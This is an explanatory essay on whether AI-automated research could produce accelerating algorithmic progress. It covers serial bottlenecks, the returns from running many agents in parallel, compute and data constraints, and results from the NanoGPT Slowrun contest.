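Suppose a new training method requires ten discoveries, each building on the one before. Each takes eight days of thinking and two days of waiting for an experiment, so one researcher needs 100 days. If the thinking in each step can't be divided, 100 copies of the researcher also need 100 days, because none of them can start a step until the previous one is finished. If one researcher thinks 100 times as fast, the thinking in each step takes about two hours, but the experiment still takes two days. The ten discoveries then take almost 21 days, and faster thinking can't reduce that below 20 because the experiments alone take that long.

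Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after a rule about computers. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster and S is how many times faster it gets. In the example, f is 0.8 and S is 100, which gives an overall speed-up of 4.8.

Having more researchers helps if a step involves several ideas to try. Suppose each step requires comparing ten ideas, and each idea takes 0.8 days of thinking and 0.2 days of testing. One researcher needs 100 days to complete ten steps. Ten copies of that researcher can take one idea each and finish a step in a day, provided there are enough chips to run ten experiments at once.

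| Researchers | Each step is one line of thought | Each step is ten ideas to compare |
|---|---|---|
| One, at normal speed | 100 days | 100 days |
| 100 copies, at normal speed | 100 days | 10 days |
| One, thinking 100 times as fast | 21 days | 21 days |
| 100 copies, thinking 100 times as fast | 21 days | 2 days |

In the right-hand column, if the copies wait for the result of each step before starting the next, 90 of the 100 are idle. They could instead prepare the second step in advance for each possible outcome of the first, but that would take 100 more copies. Preparing the third step would take another 1,000, and covering all ten steps would take about 11 billion copies in total.

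Trammell makes the same point about trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model could only be 0 or 1, just storing all the versions would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

Some problems seem to require working through steps in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. For some rules, nobody knows how to find the state after 1,000 steps much faster than by computing each step in turn, however many computers are available.

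*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) offers some evidence on how much of AI research must happen in order. It maps two real searches in which AI agents looked for better training recipes, one for a language model and one for an image generator. In the language model search, the agents tried about 723 recipes in 17 layers, where each recipe modified or combined earlier ones. The best recipe was 94% of the way down the layers, so a chain of about fifteen changes led to it.

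Even an unlimited number of agents would have needed 17 rounds to repeat that search. If every recipe took equally long to test, they would have finished at most 43 times as fast as a single agent. In Chai's simulations, the deepest recipes take ten times as long to test as the first, and most recipes lie nearer the top, so the maximum speedup falls to about 33 times.

The true limit could be higher, because agents that always start from their latest success will produce a long chain of changes even if they could have found the same changes in parallel. To find out which changes depended on earlier ones, someone would have to undo the earlier ones and check whether the later ones still helped.

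### Seven billion researchers for ten minutes

Copies also waste effort by choosing the same ideas. Suppose a field has ten equally promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. One researcher will test one idea, ten will test 6.5 on average, and 100 will test practically all ten, so increasing the number to 1,000 adds almost nothing. A manager who assigned the ideas could prevent the duplication, but would have no use for an eleventh researcher until the first results came in.

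In the growth equation, by contrast, the penalty for crowding, λ, stays the same however many researchers there are, so multiplying their number by ten always speeds up progress by the same factor. Suppose 100 researchers need a year to double efficiency. If λ is 0.6, the equation implies that about 7 billion researchers could do it in ten minutes, which is less time than many single experiments take.

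Trammell illustrates the problem with a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

### Researchers, or ways to use them

Trammell therefore adds a second input, which he calls parallelisation technology. It includes whatever helps people or AI systems divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Effective research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them in parallel. For the robot factory, an accurate simulator of the production line would count, because it would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell's example from AI is Anthropic's work on teams of agents, which lets one project use more compute.

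He thinks that researchers have usually been the scarcer input in the past. Once AI does the research, their number could grow much faster than any human workforce has, and the means of using them might not keep up. He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than the technology as a whole, progress accelerates more gently.
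- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Some invented numbers show how close together these cases can be. Suppose λ is 0.6 and r is 1.2, as in an earlier example, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The table shows what happens if the number who can usefully work at once rises more slowly.

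| Rise in the number who can usefully work at once, per doubling of efficiency | Time for each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 7% shorter |
| 1.87 times | 3% shorter |
| 1.78 times | the same |
| 1.41 times | 15% longer |
| none | 41% longer |

A small shortfall in coordination is enough to stop the acceleration when r is only a little above 1. If r were 2, a 1.41-fold rise would hold progress steady.

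This changes what we can infer from historical estimates of r. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, AI research on fixed inputs won't take off in either Trammell's model or the standard one. But if algorithms have improved faster, the outcome in Trammell's model is uncertain, because it also depends on how quickly the limit on parallel work can rise. We can learn little about that limit from past data if there were nearly always too few researchers to reach it.

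A fixed limit on parallel work matters because most models rely on a growing number of researchers. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they add AI researchers, and in his model exponential growth can't continue without these gains. Such a limit would have much the same effect as losing them, since researchers beyond the limit would contribute nothing.

Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, and he notes that AI researchers can also become more capable, which his limit doesn't prevent. He complains that forecasters have left out a quantity that could change whether and when AI progress takes off, and that hardly anyone has studied it.

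### What do extra agents add?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that speed and numbers add rather little. He says more agents can solve many problems sooner, but they do much less to bring harder problems within reach. He compares possible returns to adding agents. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling output takes 4 times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds only a constant amount of output. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic or even weaker returns.

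If research output grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents, adding agents could not by itself produce self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that 1,024 agents do 10 units of research a month and that each doubling of the team adds one unit. After ten doublings of efficiency, there would be about a million agents doing 20 units a month. Even if ideas got harder to find as slowly as they did in chips, each doubling would take about 15% more research than the last. The eleventh doubling would then need about four times as much research as the first and take about twice as long.

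But Naam's evidence is about how well larger teams solve harder problems, while the models he criticises make assumptions about how fast a larger workforce does research. A team's scores can level off on a difficult test even while it gets through ordinary research faster and faster.

An analysis by Ord comes closer to measuring λ. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports that Ord compared teams of agents with a single agent allowed to think for longer. To perform as well as one agent, a team of four needed about twice as many tokens (word fragments) in total, so each member wrote half as much and the team could finish in half the time. In general, ten times as many agents were worth three to five times as much thinking by one agent. This gives a λ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, which fits the 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden assumed. Ord had hoped for a lower value because it would have made an intelligence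 explosion less likely.

Ord and Naam could both be right. Suppose one agent gains 5 points on a test each time it thinks ten times as long. By Ord's measure, ten agents are worth one agent thinking about four times as long, which adds 3 points. The team's λ is fairly high, but its score rises only slightly because longer thinking doesn't help much on that test either.

Most other experiments also use tasks quite unlike research. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports that a coordinated team did 81% better than one agent on financial analysis, where members could study revenue, costs and competitors separately. On PlanCraft, a planning test whose steps must come in order, teams did up to 70% worse than one agent. This fits the ten-step example, except that the extra copies in that example made no difference instead of making results worse.

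One reason may be that agents lose information when they pass work to one another. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that on two sets of reasoning problems, a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team given the same compute. Teams did better when the text was badly corrupted. But a company can't use a whole data centre to run one agent, so with a fixed stock of chips it may have to choose between running an inefficient team and leaving hardware idle.

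Large teams can also fail to agree. In an experiment by researchers at NTT Research and Harvard, each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to identify the country. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that groups of 16 did best, because smaller groups had too little evidence and larger ones split into camps. A flag has only so many parts, so we can't infer anything about research teams from the number 16. The test closest to research is the earlier IdeaTaste comparison, in which adding more agents stopped bringing groups closer to the ideas that people published.

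The most impressive result from a large team came in September 2026, when about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to Estado de Minas' *OpenAI mobiliza milhares de agentes de IA para solucionar problema matemático* (2026), the agents worked for about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, at a cost of millions of dollars.

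One agent would have needed a century to work the same total number of hours. If Ord's range held for a team this large, which nobody has shown, the agents did in 88 hours what one agent would have done in one to six years. We can't tell from the result how much the last 9,000 agents contributed. The model was also new, and OpenAI said it was much better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, so its greater ability may explain more of the success than the number of agents does. The agents also never had to wait for a training run.

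### Better teams

AI copies should be easier to coordinate than people, because they need no schooling before they can read one another's code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to greatly increase, once, the number of researchers who can work together, though that number would still be finite.

What copies learn later is harder to share. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a forum post, argues that any further training one copy receives can be passed on to all the others. One reader objected that training a model for one task makes it slightly worse at others, so a company probably couldn't merge a million separately trained copies into one model with all their skills. Copies can still share written notes, but someone has to read them, and a larger team writes more of them.

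One risk is that copies all favour the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks today's AI teams are much less varied than human teams, but expects that companies could eventually vary them more by training copies differently. In the flag experiment, NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* found that a mixture of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than either model alone, because one relied more on what it saw and the other considered more alternatives.

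The best reply to Naam is that AI agents have quickly become better at coordinating. In 2025 most teams of agents followed roles that people had written for them, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this wouldn't last. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages, as its researcher Noam Brown explains in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, the management researcher Ethan Mollick admits that he had expected people to have to design these teams carefully, but that AI learned to organise its own work instead. Experiments with older models may therefore underestimate what a team of agents can do now.

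Newer teams of AI agents still have trouble coordinating. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, four of which spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for a single piece of fertiliser. Even with better coordination, each experiment would take just as long to run.

Trammell proposes giving groups of agents of increasing size the same research problem, such as the nanoGPT speedrun, for the same length of time. Because every group would start from the same code, differences in their results would reflect the effect of group size, not how many easy ideas earlier researchers had already found. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much such tools can raise the number of agents that can usefully work together. If that number rises as fast as efficiency gains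 add new agents, forecasters can keep using a constant λ.

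## Can algorithms keep improving if compute stays fixed?

Researchers have to test most ideas for better algorithms by training models, and that takes compute. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent about 90% of its research and training compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs for its products. If AI systems took over the research while the number of chips stayed the same, a company could do far more thinking but would have no more compute for experiments. How fast algorithms improved would then depend on how well thinking can replace experiments.

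### A maximum speed for research

Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers and no more chips. If they can often work out in advance which ideas will fail, they need fewer experiments per discovery and the laboratory speeds up a lot. If every idea needs its own test, most of the new researchers end up waiting for chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where research lies between these extremes. Economists usually combine the two inputs like this:

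research effort = [w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is experimental compute, L is thinking, and w is the weight given to compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^w × L^(1−w).

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) applies this formula to AI research. The table shows how many times faster research would go with more thinking and the same chips, assuming both inputs have equal weight and researchers don't get in one another's way.

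| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no maximum |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no maximum |

When σ is below 1, research has a maximum speed, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they are. At exactly 1, more thinking always speeds up research, but by less and less. Above 1, thinking can eventually account for nearly all research progress.

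The first column hardly changes between a σ of 0.83 and a σ of 1, so a laboratory that increased its thinking tenfold would have trouble telling a maximum of 32 from no maximum. The maximum also depends heavily on the weight of compute. With σ at 0.83, it is 243 if compute has a weight of one third, 32 if the weight is one half, and about 8 if it is two thirds.

One study of labour and machinery in American factories found a σ of about 0.7. Epoch AI argued that a similar value in AI research would end any acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson is wary of relying on the factory figure because such studies typically compare cases where the ratio of labour to machinery differs by about a factor of two, while AI could increase the supply of thinking by many factors of ten. He adds that studies over longer periods find values closer to 1, perhaps because companies need time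 to reorganise around plentiful labour, which fast AI systems might do in days or weeks. After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited thinking, he also finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible. He concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, but this estimate relies on opinions about conditions nobody has experienced.

Even a high maximum wouldn't keep progress accelerating, because ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the Jones equation and work out when progress accelerates on fixed chips:

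| σ | Progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|
| above 1 | r > 1 |
| exactly 1 | r × (1 − w) > 1 |
| below 1 | ideas get easier to find (β < 0) |

In the bottom row, research effort stops growing as it nears its maximum, so progress can accelerate only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because it implies that even a fixed team of humans would make faster and faster progress.

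### Four companies and two answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research budgets between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' time. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should buy so much more of it that compute's share of the budget rises. If the company needs both in fixed proportions, compute's share should fall.

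The companies' compute per employee rose very steeply, and Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58. At that value, if the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company will use six times as much compute per employee. Thinking could then easily substitute for compute, and a shortage of chips would not hold AI researchers back much.

But a fixed amount of compute allows fewer realistic tests as the best models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version of the model, which counts only near-frontier experiments, those close in size to a company's largest training runs. The number a company can run is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests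 that they couldn't replace experiments with more thinking. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

So the same spending pattern supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need computation, which got cheaper, or large experiments, which got more expensive. Whitfill and Wu note that they have better data for the version based on computation. But if that version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, and it changed the estimate enormously.

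The data can't settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, and the staff counts include people who do no research. For some companies and years, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They had no record of research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, this would not affect the estimates, but if it changed over time, both could be wrong. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because assuming a constant ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments fixed in the data.

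The first estimate also depends on how compute is priced. It treats compute as cheaper only when chips get cheaper, though better algorithms also let researchers do more with each chip. When Whitfill and Wu assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months and adjusted the price of compute to match, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. With a standard error of 0.10, that is hard to distinguish from 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that they don't consider the evidence for any bottleneck to be overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

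### Cutting r to a third

Ho and Whitfill work through the middle case, in which σ is 1, using their compute weight of two thirds. If the number of AI researchers doubles and the chips stay the same, research effort rises by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Doubling research effort takes eight times as many researchers. For a company with fixed chips, r is therefore a third as large as the historical estimate.

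| What the estimate of r is based on | Uncorrected | Compute weight of a half | Compute weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, counting papers | 1.89 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Computer vision, counting papers | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Language models, OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

All the corrected values are below 1, so progress would slow. With a compute weight of two thirds, the uncorrected r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate, and only the very top of Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is that high.

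Davidson accepts a correction of this kind, and he and Houlden used a compute weight of a half. He still thinks returns are comfortably high enough for acceleration when σ is 1. He starts from a higher r than Ho and Whitfill, partly because he and Eth also count improvements in how people use finished models. So his disagreement with Ho and Whitfill here is more about the uncorrected r than about compute.

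### Better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The correction assumes that a fixed stock of chips always runs the same number of experiments. Davidson objects that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, and so run twice as many experiments on such models. These savings can be large. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on better chips and did not outperform it. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but even a much smaller saving would let a laboratory test far more ideas on the same chips.

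This effect is easy to add to the Jones equation. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, as before, and also multiplies the number of experiments by 2^e. If e is 0, experiments never get cheaper, and if e is 1, they get cheaper as fast as algorithms improve. With σ at 1, progress on fixed chips accelerates if:

r × [(1 − w) + w × e] > 1

This is Ho and Whitfill's correction when e is 0. When e is 1, the correction disappears and the condition becomes r > 1. σ then doesn't matter, because thinking and experiments double together and neither becomes scarce. The maximum speeds in the first table apply to a laboratory with the algorithms it has at one moment. Each discovery can raise the maximum by making the same chips more productive.

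Progress can accelerate even if the number of experiments the same chips can run grows more slowly than efficiency. With a compute weight of two thirds and an r of 1.89, it accelerates if e is above about 0.3. At 0.3, each doubling of efficiency lets those chips run about 23% more experiments. With an r of 0.96, progress fades even if e is 1.

Nobody has measured e. Most experiments train models, while an AI researcher's thinking consists of running a model, and the compute needed for each may not fall at the same rate. If σ is below 1, whichever improves more slowly will hold research back, so research can accelerate only if r is above 1 for reducing both the compute used by experiments and the compute used by thinking. Experiments and thinking may become more alike if more experiments consist of running models to produce training data.

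The number of experiments a laboratory can run also depends on the size of the models it tests. Suppose its chips can carry out ten training runs a year at the size of its best model. A better algorithm makes each of those ten models more capable, but the laboratory still gets only ten runs if it keeps training at full size. To get more, it has to train models of the same ability with less and less compute. It could do that for a while, build up a huge workforce of efficient AI researchers, and only then use its improved methods in a full-size run.

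### Smaller tests and fewer wasted ones

If small experiments predict what will happen in large ones, the shortage of full-size runs matters less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements to the first stage of training that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute was used in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine, less than a two-hundredth of what a typical notable model took to train in 2023.

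A quarter of the improvements needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Researchers don't need to train a model to find out whether such a change harms it, but they may still need many chips for a short time to check that the change works on a large system.

Barnett counts only published experiments. He leaves out failed attempts and later work that confirmed the method in larger models, which can take much more compute than the original discovery. Among improvements that used a meaningful amount of compute, that amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth reflects what discoveries require, a fixed stock of chips would support only about a sixteenth as many such projects after three years. But researchers may have used more compute because they had more, and Barnett expects they would economise if it were scarce.

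Better judgement also saves experiments, because researchers waste fewer on bad ideas and stop unpromising ones early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times. Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design offers more direct evidence. The best model reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2.3, which was as useful for that kind of research as having 2.3 times as many chips.

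Neither result fits neatly into estimates of σ, which assume that all researchers are equally able. The gain from choosing experiments well is limited, though. If one experiment in five succeeds, a researcher who never picked a bad idea would make at most five times as many discoveries from the same number of experiments. To gain more, she would need smaller experiments or better ideas.

### If only full-size tests will do

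Suppose none of this is enough, and every improvement needs a test close to the size of the largest training runs. This could happen if the most important remaining ideas, like the transformer before them, help much more at large scale than at small scale. AI researchers would speed up progress at first by preparing each test better. After that, the number of full-size tests would limit progress, and each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last because ideas get harder to find.

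How quickly progress slowed would depend on β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If β is 0.5, each later doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. The first five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take 11 months, and the next five take more than five years. If β is only 0.2, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips, all ten doublings take 20 months. In that case, algorithms could improve about a thousandfold in under two years without any acceleration, provided that the first doubling did take only a month.

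Davidson doubts that full-size tests are indispensable, because they have already become scarcer without any obvious slowdown in algorithmic progress. Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues support his claim that they have become scarcer. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of full-size tests the world's chips could run falls by a sixth to a third each year.

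This is good evidence against a σ of zero, since no amount of extra staff could then have made up for the lost tests. It is weaker evidence against a σ such as 0.7, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years, which may have hidden part of the effect. Some of the measured progress also came from running known methods at larger scale, which required no new discovery.

Davidson adds that companies would shift to whatever kinds of improvement need the least compute, such as better data or better tools for a finished model. A shortage of chips would then stop rapid progress only if it affected every kind of improvement. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. He expects limited compute to matter little at first, but says it could well become a serious obstacle after efficiency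 has improved by a few factors of ten.

### When compute grows too

In practice companies keep adding chips, which lets them run more experiments and makes progress faster than it would be with fixed compute. But steady growth in compute doesn't by itself make progress accelerate. If algorithmic efficiency and the stock of chips each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold every year. For progress to keep speeding up, either efficiency or the stock of chips has to grow at an increasing rate.

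In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy in which AI does a share of the work in every part, including the design of chips and algorithms. The extra output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers, who produce more output and also make better chips and software. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

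Whether growth becomes explosive in the model depends on how much of the economy's income goes to labour, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field, and how many tasks AI can do. If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, growth becomes explosive at a share of only 13%. A share of 8% is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production, because the difficulty of finding ideas for better chips has risen unusually slowly.

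A simulation by Davidson and colleagues reaches infinite growth within six years, with little automation outside software. It assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between the tasks that AI does and those that only people can do, which rules out the remaining human work holding back the whole economy. With a lower σ, each additional AI worker would add less and less, and growth from AI would trail off.

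The team considers such bottlenecks important, but finds that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks fast enough. It also warns that an economy barely past the threshold could take many decades to reach extreme growth. The simulation shows that growth through chips and the wider economy could make up for weak returns in software, but the six-year figure depends on leaving out the kind of bottleneck that would cause the most delay.

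A similar process already happens at AI companies, where better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could in principle sustain acceleration even if nobody discovered better algorithms. But it is slower than improving software, and it depends on permission to build data centres. They cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

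## Can algorithms keep improving if data stays fixed?

Developers who buy more chips also need more text to train on, but the supply of text grows far more slowly than computing power. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the compute spent on the first stage of training grows fourfold a year, while text on the web grows 3% a year. If text runs short, developers will need better algorithms to get more out of the text they already have.

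### Why extra compute achieves less

Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with more compute increases parameters and text in equal proportion. If there is no more text, she can only make the model larger or train it on the same text again. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted this curve to models of up to 600 million parameters:

loss = 1.35 + 205/N^0.283 + 16,597/D^0.435

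N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Enlarging the model shrinks only the middle term. The table applies the curve to a model that starts with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens.

| Compute | Loss if text grows with the model | Loss if text stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 10 times | 2.25 | 2.38 |
| 100 times | 1.95 | 2.22 |
| unlimited | 1.35 | 2.03 |

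Training on the same text repeatedly helps for a while. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that up to four passes over a text are nearly as good as new text. With more passes, a model increasingly learns quirks of that text, and its predictions on other text eventually get worse. In small experiments, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) found that the loss on unseen text was lowest after 9 to 14 passes and then rose.

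Data efficiency is the inverse of the amount of data needed to reach a given capability. It can rise while compute efficiency falls. If a new method needs half as much text as the old one but four times as much compute, data efficiency doubles and compute efficiency falls to a quarter. Distillation can raise compute efficiency while lowering data efficiency. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute, but required training the larger model first.

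### What 200 million tokens can teach

Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, about 1,500 novels' worth, and looked for the best model that unlimited compute could produce. With standard methods, the loss got no lower than 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues first improved training by increasing weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so that the model keeps mainly the patterns that the text reinforces repeatedly. The best setting for large models was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models then did better again, and the researchers estimated that the loss would approach 3.43 as models grew.

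Ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately from different random starting points, helped more. Averaging the models' predictions cancels out some of their errors. Doubling the number of models roughly halves the part of the loss that this method can remove. One model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57. By the fitted curve, two would reach about 3.46, four about 3.40 and an unlimited number 3.34. The rest of the loss remains because all the models learned from the same text and share some errors. Using larger models and changing their settings to suit an ensemble lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

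Standard methods would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that limit, an estimate extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard methods. But each model was 140 times as large as the Chinchilla rule recommends for so little text, and made about 16 passes over it. Altogether, the ensemble used roughly 10,000 times as much compute as training one model of the recommended size for one pass.

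Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but distillation can reduce the amount. The team had eight models jointly write new text, mixed it with the original, and trained a single small model on the mixture. That model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even text from a single model of the same size helped, though it added no new information about the world.

### The Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the problem into a public contest. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss wins. The NanoGPT speedrun rewards fast training, so it excludes slow methods that use text well, such as ensembles. On the Slowrun's unlimited track, entrants can use up to 64 H100 chips for a week.

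In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) introduced a reference curve for converting losses into data efficiency. The curve shows the loss that nanochat, the inexpensive program for training GPT-2-level models, reaches with different amounts of text. For example, nanochat needs a billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.05, so an entrant who reaches it with 100 million is ten times as data-efficient. The table applies this curve to selected records on the unlimited track and to the result from *q0*.

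| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Data efficiency | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model, heavy weight decay | 3.402 | 3.9 times | 6 |
| 27 February | Eight models averaged | 3.264 | 5.2 times | 54 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 8.0 times | 130 |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some layers | 3.045 | 10.1 times | 700 |
| 23 April | More models and several smaller changes | 3.001 | 12.1 times | 2,200 |
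| June | Hundreds of saved copies, combined by weight | 2.987 | 12.9 times | not given |

Q Labs announced the tenfold gain on 19 March, within weeks of the start. But between February and April, data efficiency rose threefold while compute rose about 350-fold, so much of the progress came from using more compute.

The June method also saves compute. Mandal and colleagues repeatedly raise and lower the size of the updates within one training run and save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle, instead of training every model from scratch. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before. They then use a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the average. The method needed 56 passes to match eight separately trained models that had made 256 passes between them. But going from 256 to 960 passes raised data efficiency only from 12 to 12.9.

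These multiples look larger than Kim and colleagues' partly because they are measured against a weaker baseline, nanochat. With 100 million tokens, nanochat's loss is 4.73, while Mandal and colleagues' model reaches 3.80 in a single ordinary pass, which already counts as 2.3-fold data efficiency. Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a carefully tuned baseline trained repeatedly on the same text.

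### Old ideas that had little use before

The Slowrun's one-hour track is better evidence about how hard ideas are to find, because it holds compute nearly fixed. Entrants lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, which raised data efficiency from 3.9-fold to 6.1-fold. The first five improvements raised data efficiency by about a quarter in five days, while the next 14 took 54 days to raise it by another quarter.

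The slowdown looks as if entrants found the easiest ideas first, but as in the speedrun, early entrants were partly adopting known techniques. One of the first five improvements was the pattern of connections from a 2015 image-processing network, which had already helped in the speedrun. Nobody has published how many hours entrants spent or how many attempts failed, so we can't use the slowdown to measure how hard ideas are to find.

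The successful methods on the unlimited track were also old. Researchers were using ensembles by 2000, distillation by 2015 and saved copies from a single run by 2017. These methods were easy to find, but developers had little reason to use them while new text was cheaper. When a resource becomes scarce, ideas that save it become worth using, and progress can be fast until people have tried the known ones. The Slowrun's first months are therefore better evidence of how little attention researchers had given this area than of how many deep ideas remain in it.

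Yang and colleagues' simplified mathematical model suggests that if no new ideas arrive, an ensemble's loss approaches a floor set by the shared text. Halving the remaining distance to that floor takes between 2 and 16 times as much compute in the cases they analyse. A different training method can have a lower floor, and there is probably a lot of room for improvement. People may learn language from about 50 to 100 million tokens, which is why Stern and colleagues chose budgets of that size, though people also learn by seeing and acting.

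It is unclear whether the gains would hold at the scale of leading models. Kim and colleagues found roughly fivefold gains in estimated data efficiency at every dataset size they tried, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and they expect the advantage to persist with more data. But leading models train on trillions of tokens, and few companies could afford even a small fraction of the extra compute that the best ensemble needed.

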